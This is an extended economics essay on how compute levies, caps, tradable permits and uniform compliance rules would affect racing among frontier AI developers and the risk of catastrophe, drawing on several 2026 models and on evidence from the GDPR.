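The table compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for every developer to maximise their joint payoff.

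| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

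The common rule has to cut research almost to nothing because arrival depends only weakly on the research share. In the model, total compute doubles every six months and the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. If *x* is the percentage of compute spent on research, the period lasts *T* months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving *x* from 50 to 25 gives *T* = 22.1, a delay of only about four months. The slower developer reaches each later stage with more computing power, which makes up much of the lost time.

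By the same formula, a levy that cut research compute by 10 percent would lengthen the period by about 18 days, from 18 to 18.6 months. If the price elasticity were 0.2, a 10 percent levy would add only about three days.

Gan estimates that each month of delay at the racing pace lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. Cumulative hazard, *H*, is the danger added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A chance of 75 percent corresponds to *H* = 1.39, so an 18-day delay would reduce it to just under 74 percent.

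Even that may be too optimistic, because developers can still protect their research under a levy on all compute. Suppose a developer's compute falls from 100 units to 90. It can keep 50 units in capability research, keep safety at 5 percent of the total, and cut its customers' compute from 45 units to 35.5. In Gan's model it would do this, and the levy would not delay the period at all. A real company would protect research less fully, because serving customers brings in revenue, which the model leaves out.

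The reward for speed is also large compared with a modest levy. Gan's figures imply that arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, before accounting for the added danger. Most of that gain comes from better odds of winning. For a hypothetical company with $500 billion at stake, the gain is nearly $14 billion.

The company would need about 20 percent more research compute to arrive a month earlier. If it spent $10 billion a quarter on compute, roughly what Anthropic spends now, and used half of it for research, the extra compute would cost about $6 billion over 18 months. A 10 percent levy would add $600 million to that, less than a twentieth of the gain from arriving earlier.

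Gan finds that a developer that slows down alone doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three cuts its research to the share set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but this drop is only 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so it leaves this incentive to race in place.

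Requiring more safety work helps, but developers offset some of the benefit by doing more capability research. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, using compute that had served their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed with the same safety share, the chance would be 4 percent.

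More surprisingly, developers in Gan's model would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan acknowledges that, in practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing helps foreign rivals. The model also includes only one kind of catastrophe, loss of control, so it doesn't count the misuse that published AI models could make easier.

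The size of these effects depends on figures that Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The result that competition drives most of the racing therefore follows partly from these assumptions. With an assumed 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and competition accounts for less of the difference.

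### More competitors, or richer ones

Gan's results suggest that developers would race less hard if there were fewer of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, each company divides its resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety.

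In Gan's model, each company brings its own compute, so adding a company increases the industry's total. If each company's research remains as dangerous as before, existing companies may respond to a new competitor by doing less research. Total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, but this numerical result may not hold for other values.

The models differ more on what happens when companies have less to spend, which is the direct effect of a levy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer resources per company always delay AGI, but whether its arrival becomes safer depends on the number of companies. When there are few, they expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources can make them safer by letting them pursue both speed and safety. Above a critical number, each company expects to lose from AGI but races anyway, and extra resources make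 its arrival more dangerous.

UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it competed, so the company may as well compete and hope to win. She also says "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

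A levy could therefore delay AGI, but it could make AGI's arrival more dangerous if there are only a few serious competitors and safer if there are many. Frontier AI has perhaps five leading developers, but we can't tell from that number alone which case applies, because the critical number depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much it is worth to a company.

The levy might also change the number of competitors. If it drove out a company with a realistic chance of reaching AGI first, it could reduce the pressure on the rest. This is less likely if the levy mainly hurts universities and start-ups that were never in the race.

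### When rivals slow down on their own

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies interested only in profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each company can set its speed anywhere from zero to one, and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is less than one. If the leading company's capability moves ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unlike Gan's developers, these companies can watch each other and react.

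Let *u* be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *v* the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, λ, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The simplest strategies they study, which depend only on the companies' current positions, then give three outcomes:

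- If λ is below (1 − g)(u − v), the companies race and can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(u − v) and (1 − g)u, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)u, a safe pace can last, and a company would no longer choose to race at all times against a rival that did.

In one of the paper's examples, *u* is 2, *v* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard, 0.9, falls between them. For each unit of its starting profit, a leader gets a payoff of 0.345 if it races from the beginning, and 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and then has to race again. Two evenly matched companies would get 0.40 each if both kept to the safe pace, but they can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to end.

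Development is free in this model, so the model can't directly show the effect of more expensive compute. A charge that took away part of the profit from greater capability would act like a lower *u*. If the hazard were constant whenever capability was ahead of safety, the charge would lower both boundaries and make restraint easier to sustain. An ordinary levy on chips would have this effect only if developers paid noticeably more to go faster, and the comparison with Gan's figures suggests a 10 percent levy would not be enough.

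Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies also make a safe pace easier to sustain. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that can hide a new model until release can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When the effective hazard is in the middle range and the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)*u*, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

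Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all conclude that companies can end up racing even when all would be better off going slower. They differ more on how rivals respond when one company slows first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow too if the company's promise to slow is credible. In Gan's main case, rivals slow somewhat after a large cut but hardly respond to a very small one, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up in the middle range.

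Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. Their model therefore leaves out Jensen and colleagues' main worry, that companies short of compute or under competitive pressure will do less safety work.

### Where should safety compute come from?

If a government wants more compute to go into safety research, that compute has to come from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The model has one regulated developer and the same dangerous period as the racing paper. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

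Taking compute from customers leaves the timetable unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once capability research is finished. The better choice depends largely on how much of that compute can serve them.

In Gan's main calibration, safety compute should come only from customers' share if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends. Below that level, capability research should give up some compute as well. If almost all the research chips could serve customers as soon as the research finished, finishing on time would be very valuable to customers, so it would make sense to keep the timetable and reduce their service during the period. However, data centres built for training may be hard to convert, in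 which case a delay would harm customers less.

The answer also depends on how a developer uses its compute now. Gan reports that in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. When capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could use every chip freed from research. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 73 percent can include safety work and internal use.

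Gan also finds that safety research paid for by customers should come early, since knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. Under the main comparison's limit on lost services, early research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also reduces capability research.

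Gan's regulator holds capability research steady, whereas a tax on inference would encourage more of it, so the tax would not automatically produce the same benefit. A levy that exempted safety research would make that research relatively cheaper, but it would also give developers a reason to label other research as safety work. Gan notes that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

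### What could test these models

All these results depend on assumptions about danger that nobody has measured. Gan describes the calibrations as illustrative scenarios, not estimates of any developer's risk. The values of θ in Jensen and colleagues' work and *g* in Fudenberg and Koh's are also unknown.

The most useful data would show how developers divide their compute among capability research, safety and customers, and how the split changes when compute is scarce or expensive. If safety's share fell whenever budgets tightened, a general levy would look more dangerous. Researchers would also need to know how much failures fall in models of different sizes when developers devote more compute to safety, which would help them estimate θ. Repeated tests for the same failures, such as models exceeding their instructions, would be more informative than each developer's own safety score.

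Release dates could provide evidence about racing. If a rival's surprise launch leads developers to shorten their safety testing, competition probably matters as much as these models assume. But a developer may also shorten its tests because it has improved them, so an outsider would need records of the planned testing as well as the final schedule.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' choices in the previous round. This supports the idea that competition can make people take risks they might otherwise avoid, but the participants were not running companies, and the experiment did not vary the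 price of compute.

Voluntary safety measures at real companies might offer a better test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have adopted similar measures but finds limited evidence of how well they work over time. Records of which measures each company kept or dropped when a rival moved ahead would show whether a lead lets developers be more careful, as Jensen and colleagues assume in their case for a very large subsidy.

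## Can a tax or a cap be set when the size of the risk is disputed?

Instead of taxing compute, a government can cap how much a developer may use. Officials need an estimate of the harm to set either a tax or a cap, and leading researchers disagree about how large the harm is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites three winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown.

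### When a cap beats a tax

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) is the standard comparison of taxes and caps. If officials knew exactly how much harm compute did and what it was worth to developers, it would make no difference which they chose, because they could either cap compute at the right amount or set the tax that led developers to choose that amount. The two differ only when officials misjudge something. For example, if a developer values compute more than officials expected, a tax lets it use more than they intended, while a cap holds it to the intended amount even if some extra compute would have been worth the harm.

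Weitzman's formula is about producing something desirable, such as clean air. Rewritten for compute, it is

Δ = σ²(c − d) ÷ 2c²

Here Δ is the average advantage of a tax over a cap, in dollars. With each unit of compute the developer uses, the value of another unit to the developer falls by *c* dollars and the marginal harm rises by *d* dollars. σ² is the variance of the officials' error about what a unit is worth. A tax is better if *c* is larger than *d*, and a cap if *d* is larger. The advantage of the better policy grows with σ².

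The frontier developer in the two-group example uses 100 units without a tax and gives up one unit for every dollar of tax, so *c* is 1. Suppose its first 75 units are harmless and marginal harm then rises by $4 with each further unit, so *d* is 4. At 80 units, one more unit is worth $20 to the developer after paying for the chips and does $20 of harm, so a $20 tax and a cap of 80 units look equally good. But suppose officials have misjudged the value of each unit to the developer by $5, and are equally likely to have guessed too low or too high.

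| True value of a unit | Use with a $20 tax | Use with a cap of 80 | Advantage of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 more than officials think | 85 | 80 | $37.50 |
| $5 less than officials think | 75 | 80 | $37.50 |

In the first case, the tax allows five extra units worth $112.50 to the developer that do $150 of harm. In the second, it deters five units worth $87.50 that would have done only $50 of harm. If every unit did $20 of harm instead, *d* would be zero and the tax would be better by $12.50.

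The case for a cap is strongest when danger begins suddenly. In the earlier example, a model gained a dangerous ability at 95 units, and a tax slightly above $5 kept the developer below that point. But if each unit is worth $2 more to the developer than officials think, the developer will use 96.5 units under a $5.50 tax, and the tax will prevent no harm. A cap of 94 units would still work if officials know where the danger begins.

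A cap also lets officials choose the size of the cut even if they don't know how strongly developers respond to price, though they won't know what the cut will cost. Whitfill and Wu's results conflict on how strong that response is, so the question remains open.

The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm itself. If people agree on how steeply harm rises, those who think the official estimate of its level is too low will find the tax too low and the cap too loose, so they have no reason to prefer one to the other. A dispute about steepness does affect the choice, because someone who expects developers to lose control of AI at a certain scale should favour a cap, while someone who thinks harm grows in proportion to use should favour a tax.

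Officials can also misjudge harm and value in the same direction. A breakthrough in training might make compute both more profitable and more dangerous than they expected, and a tax would then let use rise just when compute was more dangerous. Suppose again that every unit does the same harm, which officials put at $20, but that whenever they underestimate or overestimate a unit's value by $5, they misjudge its harm by the same amount in the same direction. The tax's advantage of $12.50 then becomes a disadvantage of $12.50.

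A tax compares better with caps when there are more developers, because officials' errors about different companies partly cancel out and the tax moves compute to the companies that value it most. If the table had five developers instead of one, officials' errors about them were independent, and harm depended on their combined compute, the tax would beat separate caps by $2.50. But if the correlation between the errors were more than about 0.06, the caps would be better again. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so officials who misjudge one have probably misjudged the others too.

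Weitzman rejected an idea central to Masur and Posner's case for Pigouvian taxes, that a tax requires less information, because he thought finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right quantity. The disagreement nearly disappears when marginal harm is constant, since officials can set the tax equal to the harm. When marginal harm rises with compute use, they need to know both the harm and the value of compute to find the point where the two meet.

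A government acting alone may choose differently from one that considers the whole world. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when governments act strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each should compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits when choosing between a tax and a cap. In the example in the table, if a country received all the value of the compute but suffered only a fifth of the harm, its marginal harm would rise by $0.80 a unit instead of $4, so it would choose a tax even though a cap would be better for the world.

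### Developers who think the risk is small

In Weitzman's model, the developer's opinion of the danger doesn't matter because it pays the same tax whatever it believes. Its opinion does matter if the tax depends on harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose society puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 1,000 and the developer puts it at one in 100,000. If the developer must pay for any damage after it happens, it expects to pay $10 million, while society expects $1 billion of harm. The developer will therefore release the product if it expects a profit of $100 million.

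Guerreiro and colleagues study this disagreement in a model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its product to everyone immediately or try it on a limited number of users first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also does harm while it runs. The developer is more optimistic than society about the risk, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

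A tax on realised harm leads to the best outcome if the developer and society have the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. A tax on the harm the regulator expects does better. After the trial, the regulator can take all the revenue from a product whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, so even the most optimistic developer gains nothing by releasing it.

Under this tax, an optimistic developer still wants to include too many users in the trial, because it expects good news and so overvalues the information. The regulator could correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs. But if asked, the developer would exaggerate its worry, because more worried developers would pay less tax.

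Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial with 100,000 users is certain to reveal the harm and one with 25,000 has an even chance. If the regulator thinks 25,000 is the best size, a developer that values the information twice as highly relative to its cost as the regulator does would choose 100,000. A tax could bring that developer down to 25,000, but the same rate would push a developer that values the information less relative to its cost below 25,000. The best single rate is therefore a compromise between the rates that would suit each developer.

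A limit of 25,000 users works for both developers, since each wants a trial at least that large. After the trial, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this two-stage rule produces the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

A tax can achieve the same result if it has a sharp enough step. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator could charge nothing for a trial of exactly the right size and a prohibitive amount for any other size. This stepped tax is in effect a limit on the size of the trial, enforced through the tax system. An ordinary tax, with one rate for every user, does not achieve the same result.

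"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If LeCun and Sutton are right but the regulator shares Hinton's fears, the two-stage rule will keep useful products off the market. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's opinion under this rule, but someone still has to decide how large the risk is. The rule also depends on no developer being more worried than society, because a limit can't make a reluctant developer run a larger trial.

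The model concerns the release of a finished product, so it doesn't cover how much compute developers should use for training. It leaves out harm that happens inside the company before any user has access, and because it includes only one developer, it can't show whether rivals would rush their trials. A trial is useful only if the developer can withdraw the product afterwards. For an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator either allow or forbid it.

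The three economists cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real trial. It shows that a company may limit a release to learn about the risks, which many people thought implausible when the economists first presented their work. In the economists' model, developers also run such trials voluntarily, but they include more users than society would want.

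### Why another model favours the tax

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Joshua Gans, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about taxes. In its model, two competing technologies may each turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using them. Before the second period, the government taxes each technology by the amount of harm it expects from that technology. If the government can set this tax freely, companies adopt the right technology in the right places. With one further assumption about how research effort turns into progress, scientists also divide their time correctly between the two technologies.

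The results differ mainly because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that beliefs differ and are private, and they give this as the reason taxes fail in their model. In both models, a tax set in advance leads to the right final decision about whether to release a product. The models differ more at the earlier stage, where an optimistic developer chooses too large a trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, while everyone in Gans's main case makes the right first-period choices without a tax.

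Gans also assumes that harm is never more than twice the value of one step of technical progress. A technology that has advanced by two steps is therefore worth using even if it turns out to be harmful. This assumption may be reasonable for a polluting engine, but it excludes the catastrophes that make it so hard to set a tax for AI risk. Gans doubts that governments could tax a technology before anyone has shown that it is harmful. He therefore goes on to compare policies that begin only when there is evidence of harm, which would be too late for a disaster that gives no warning.

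Leading researchers disagree publicly about the risk, which suggests that developers and regulators don't broadly agree about it either. This makes Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption look more realistic for severe harm. If developers and regulators did broadly agree, there would be good reason to prefer Gans's tax.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Charges collected after a disaster have a second weakness even if everybody agrees about the risk, because a company can't pay more than it has. For the same $1 trillion disaster, the table shows what a developer would expect to pay if the law made it liable for everything, and what it would expect to pay if it had only $100 billion.

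| | Developer believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Developer believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay for all the damage | $1 billion | $10 million |
| It has $100 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

Because its assets are limited, a developer that shares society's estimate of the risk expects to pay only a tenth of the harm society expects, and the optimistic developer expects to pay a thousandth. Raising the legal penalty doesn't change this, because a disaster would bankrupt the company either way. A precaution that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save the company no money. If the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster were annual, a precaution that halved it would be worth $500 million a year to society, but only $50 million to the developer that shares society's estimate.

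Collecting the money in advance avoids most of this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that shares society's beliefs but can never owe more tax than it earns in sales. An advance tax on expected harm still leads it to make the right decision about full release. During the trial, however, the tax may take all the revenue and still fall short of the harm. An extra user then costs the developer little or nothing but adds to the harm to others, so the developer makes the trial too large. The two-stage rule still works because a limit on users does not depend on what the developer can pay.

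Compulsory insurance is another way to make developers pay before a disaster. An insurer risking its own money would have a reason to estimate the risk carefully and charge reckless developers more. But insurers have limited assets too, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that some large ones have tried to exclude AI from companies' policies. If no insurer will offer enough cover, requiring developers to buy it would amount to a ban.

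### Good opportunities or an appetite for gambling

Bank regulators face a similar choice between charges and limits. *A Pigovian Approach to Liquidity Regulation* (Perotti and Suarez, 2011) studies banks that fund long-term loans with short-term borrowing. This borrowing lets a bank lend more but also makes a financial crisis more likely, because many of the bank's lenders may demand their money back at once.

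Perotti and Suarez find that a tax on short-term borrowing works well if banks differ mainly in their lending opportunities. Banks with many good opportunities pay the tax and keep borrowing, while those with few cut back. A common limit would prevent some of the best lending. Limits work better if banks differ mainly in their appetite for gambling, because a bank that has little to lose by failing, or is overconfident, will pay the tax and keep gambling. Perotti and Suarez conclude that a good policy generally needs both a tax and limits, since a tax works well again once other rules have controlled the gambling.

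AI developers probably differ both in how much they can earn from compute and in how optimistic and willing to gamble they are. One may buy another unit of compute because customers will pay for what it produces, and another because its investors would rather risk everything than fall behind. If the unit is worth $30 to each of them, a $20 tax stops neither. Among the frontier companies, differences in optimism and willingness to gamble probably matter most for the risk of catastrophe, which favours limits over taxes.

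The comparison with banks is imperfect because short-term borrowing is itself a source of danger in a banking crisis, while the same amount of compute can be dangerous or harmless. Bank regulators can also see whether a bank's owners have enough of their own money at stake, but there is no similar measure of an AI developer's overconfidence. A uniform cap tight enough to restrain the most reckless developer would also restrain a careful one with valuable uses for its compute.

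### Caps and tradable permits

A government that wants to cap total compute could issue permits and let developers trade them. Trading reduces the cost of a cap because permits go to whoever values them most. This works well for carbon dioxide, but with AI the highest bidder may also be the most dangerous developer.

The original two-group example, where only the frontier developer does harm, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the government gives each group permits for 95 units.

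| Policy | Frontier developer's use | Small developers' use | Expected harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 95 units each, no trading | 95 | 95 | $950 | $14 |
| 95 units each, with trading | 99 | 91 | $990 | $45 |

If permits can be traded, the small developers sell four to the frontier developer at $1 each, and the result is the same as under a flat tax of $1. Both sides gain from the sale, but the people exposed to the risk lose $40. The government could require the frontier developer to hand over several permits for each unit it uses, but setting that ratio would require knowing how dangerous the developers are relative to one another.

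*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's comparison, finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones even when the trading ratio reflects the expected benefits of regulating each good. If a cut in one good doesn't change the benefit of cutting another, tradable limits never beat both prices and fixed limits. This may roughly hold for AI developers if any one of them could cause a disaster alone, because a cut by one company would then do little to reduce the danger from another.

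Permit schemes also commonly let holders save permits for later, which could be risky for AI. A power station that saves permits one year may be able to emit more the next. A developer that saved training permits could use them all on one unusually large run, which might produce the new ability that the government feared.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit system for AI with different aims. They want to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete with the leading developers. Companies above a certain size would receive free annual allowances for the power they use to run models for customers, and could sell or save any they didn't use. The system would not cover training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all development would harm advanced research.

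Each company's allowance would be its output in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP and by an adjustment factor. If the factor is 1, a company that uses 20 percent less power per FLOP than the benchmark gets an allowance large enough for 25 percent more computing than it does now, and it can sell the surplus.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use fewer FLOP under their system than without it. In their model, the price of an allowance acts like a tax on each FLOP. With one choice of values, an allowance price equal to 10 percent of the cost of a FLOP would cut use by nearly 5 percent. But their proof assumes that the number of free allowances a company receives is fixed, while their proposal ties that number to the company's output. If the number adjusted immediately, a company exactly at the benchmark would receive another free allowance for every one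 it used, so it would have no reason to compute less. Delaying the adjustment would restore part of the incentive.

Total compute could therefore keep growing under this "cap" as companies grew. That suits a policy meant to reward efficiency without holding back the industry, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Selling allowances might even support more competitors, which could intensify the race between developers. A permit system aimed at severe risk would have to cover training and fix total compute. The government would also have to lower that total as better methods reduced the compute needed to train dangerous abilities, and restrict purchases of allowances by the developers it considered most dangerous.

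## What happens when every developer must follow the same rules?

Under uniform regulation, much of the cost of a duty such as reporting serious incidents doesn't depend on a company's size, so economists treat it as a fixed cost. Its effects therefore differ greatly from those of a levy, which grows with the compute a company uses.

### A fixed cost for every developer

Suppose complying with a rule costs every developer $1 million a year, mostly in salaries for testers and lawyers. That is 20 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $5 million a year and 0.0025 percent for one that earns $40 billion.

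Once a company has paid the $1 million, another hour of training costs the same as before, so a company that stays in business has no reason to compute less. But the duty may lead a small company to close, or stop someone from founding one, so it reduces total compute mainly by removing companies that use little of it. Having fewer competitors might ease the race between developers, as it does in some of the models, but $1 million a year won't drive out a rival that spends billions.

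The burden multiplies if each government writes its own version of the duty. If ten American states each required a different $1 million set of tests, the firm earning $5 million would have to spend twice its revenue on testing. Bommasani and colleagues say that harmonising rules between states is critical to reducing compliance burdens.

Measured compliance costs weigh most heavily on medium-sized firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) used data on occupations to estimate the share of payroll that American firms spend on compliance work. The average is 1.34 percent, and the share is highest at around 500 employees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, medium-sized firms bear a compliance burden 47 percent greater than small firms and 18 percent greater than large ones.

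If all compliance costs were fixed, the smallest firms would bear the heaviest burden relative to their size. The researchers suggest that fixed costs explain why the burden is lighter for large firms than for medium-sized ones, and that tiered rules and uneven enforcement may also shape the pattern. Many American rules exempt small firms, so these figures reflect existing regulation and don't show what would happen if every firm had the same duties.

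### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to a uniform rule. It covers companies anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU. The maximum fine is 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a firm earning €5 million could in theory be fined four times its revenue.

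*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the run-up to GDPR, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. About a third of all apps left around that time, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

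The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3 percent of use. The drop in new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the value users get from the market by 32 percent, not counting any benefit from better privacy. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 percent, although it had already been falling.

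It is hard to prove that the GDPR caused all of this, because the study has no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. Either the law had a worldwide effect or something else also caused apps to leave. Two findings support the first explanation. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that didn't, and the number of new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

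Large suppliers gained market share at first. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration had risen by 17 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook. So a uniform rule can help large companies even when small ones can afford to comply, if customers think a large supplier is legally safer.

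Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. This recovery is hard to interpret. Small suppliers may have learned to comply. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may also have decided they could ignore the law. The number of suppliers per website had also been growing for years and might have risen further without the GDPR.

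*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing. This is equivalent to a 22 percent rise in the cost of data, and the rise was smaller for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The study excludes multinationals, which may have found the added costs easier to bear.

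Demirer and colleagues also cite survey estimates that complying costs small and medium-sized businesses $1.7 million and large ones $70 million, so part of the cost grows with company size. A large company would still pay a smaller share of its revenue if that revenue were more than about 41 times the smaller company's.

The GDPR evidence is most relevant to start-ups and small open-weight developers. If uniform AI rules had similar effects, many small projects would disappear, including some that would have become valuable. The effect on severe risk would depend on whether the remaining developers became safer, which these studies can't show.

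### Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a typical system worth €170,000, the Commission expected the developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

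A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, found a larger fixed cost. The law requires a quality-management system, meaning internal procedures for checking that products comply. A company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, concluded that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. CEPS researchers replied that this figure was for a company starting from nothing, and that many companies already had such procedures.

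These estimates appeared before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer pays. But they do show that a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Setting up a quality-management system for €330,000 would cost a company with €5 million in annual revenue 6.6 percent of that revenue. Anthropic, at its recent rate, spends €330,000 on compute and infrastructure in about five minutes.

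### One limit that binds only the largest

A uniform rule doesn't have to impose the same cost on every developer. If a government capped every company's compute at the same level, only the largest companies would have to change anything.

In the earlier two-group example, only the frontier developer, with 100 units, did any harm. Suppose the small developers are ten companies with 10 units each. A limit of 90 units per company would remove the whole $50 loss, because it would reduce the frontier developer's use to the ideal amount without affecting the others.

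That result depends on the dangerous developer being the largest. The table adds a harmless large developer that uses 100 units and, like the dangerous one, cuts its use by one unit for each dollar of tax.

| Large developers | Loss with no policy | Loss with the best flat tax | Loss with the best common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous (100 units) | $50 | $45 | $0 |
| One dangerous (100 units), one harmless (100 units) | $50 | $45 | $25 |
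| One dangerous (50 units), one harmless (100 units) | $50 | $45 | $50 |

In the second row, the best limit is 95 units, which is too loose for one developer and too tight for the other. In the third row, any limit low enough to restrain the dangerous developer would halve the harmless one's use, so having no limit is better.

Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, works out when the best policy includes a limit. In the previous section, a cap could beat a tax because officials misjudged what compute was worth. Kang gives a separate reason. Officials can't see how much harm each buyer does, so they have to offer everyone the same price schedule. That schedule can vary the price with the amount bought and can set a maximum purchase.

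Under any such schedule, buyers who value the good more will buy at least as much as the others. This is a problem if the keenest buyers are so harmful that they should ideally buy less. The closest the regulator can get is to hold the keenest buyers to the same amount as the next keenest, which means setting a limit. Kang compares the full cost of a unit to society with how much the buyer values it:

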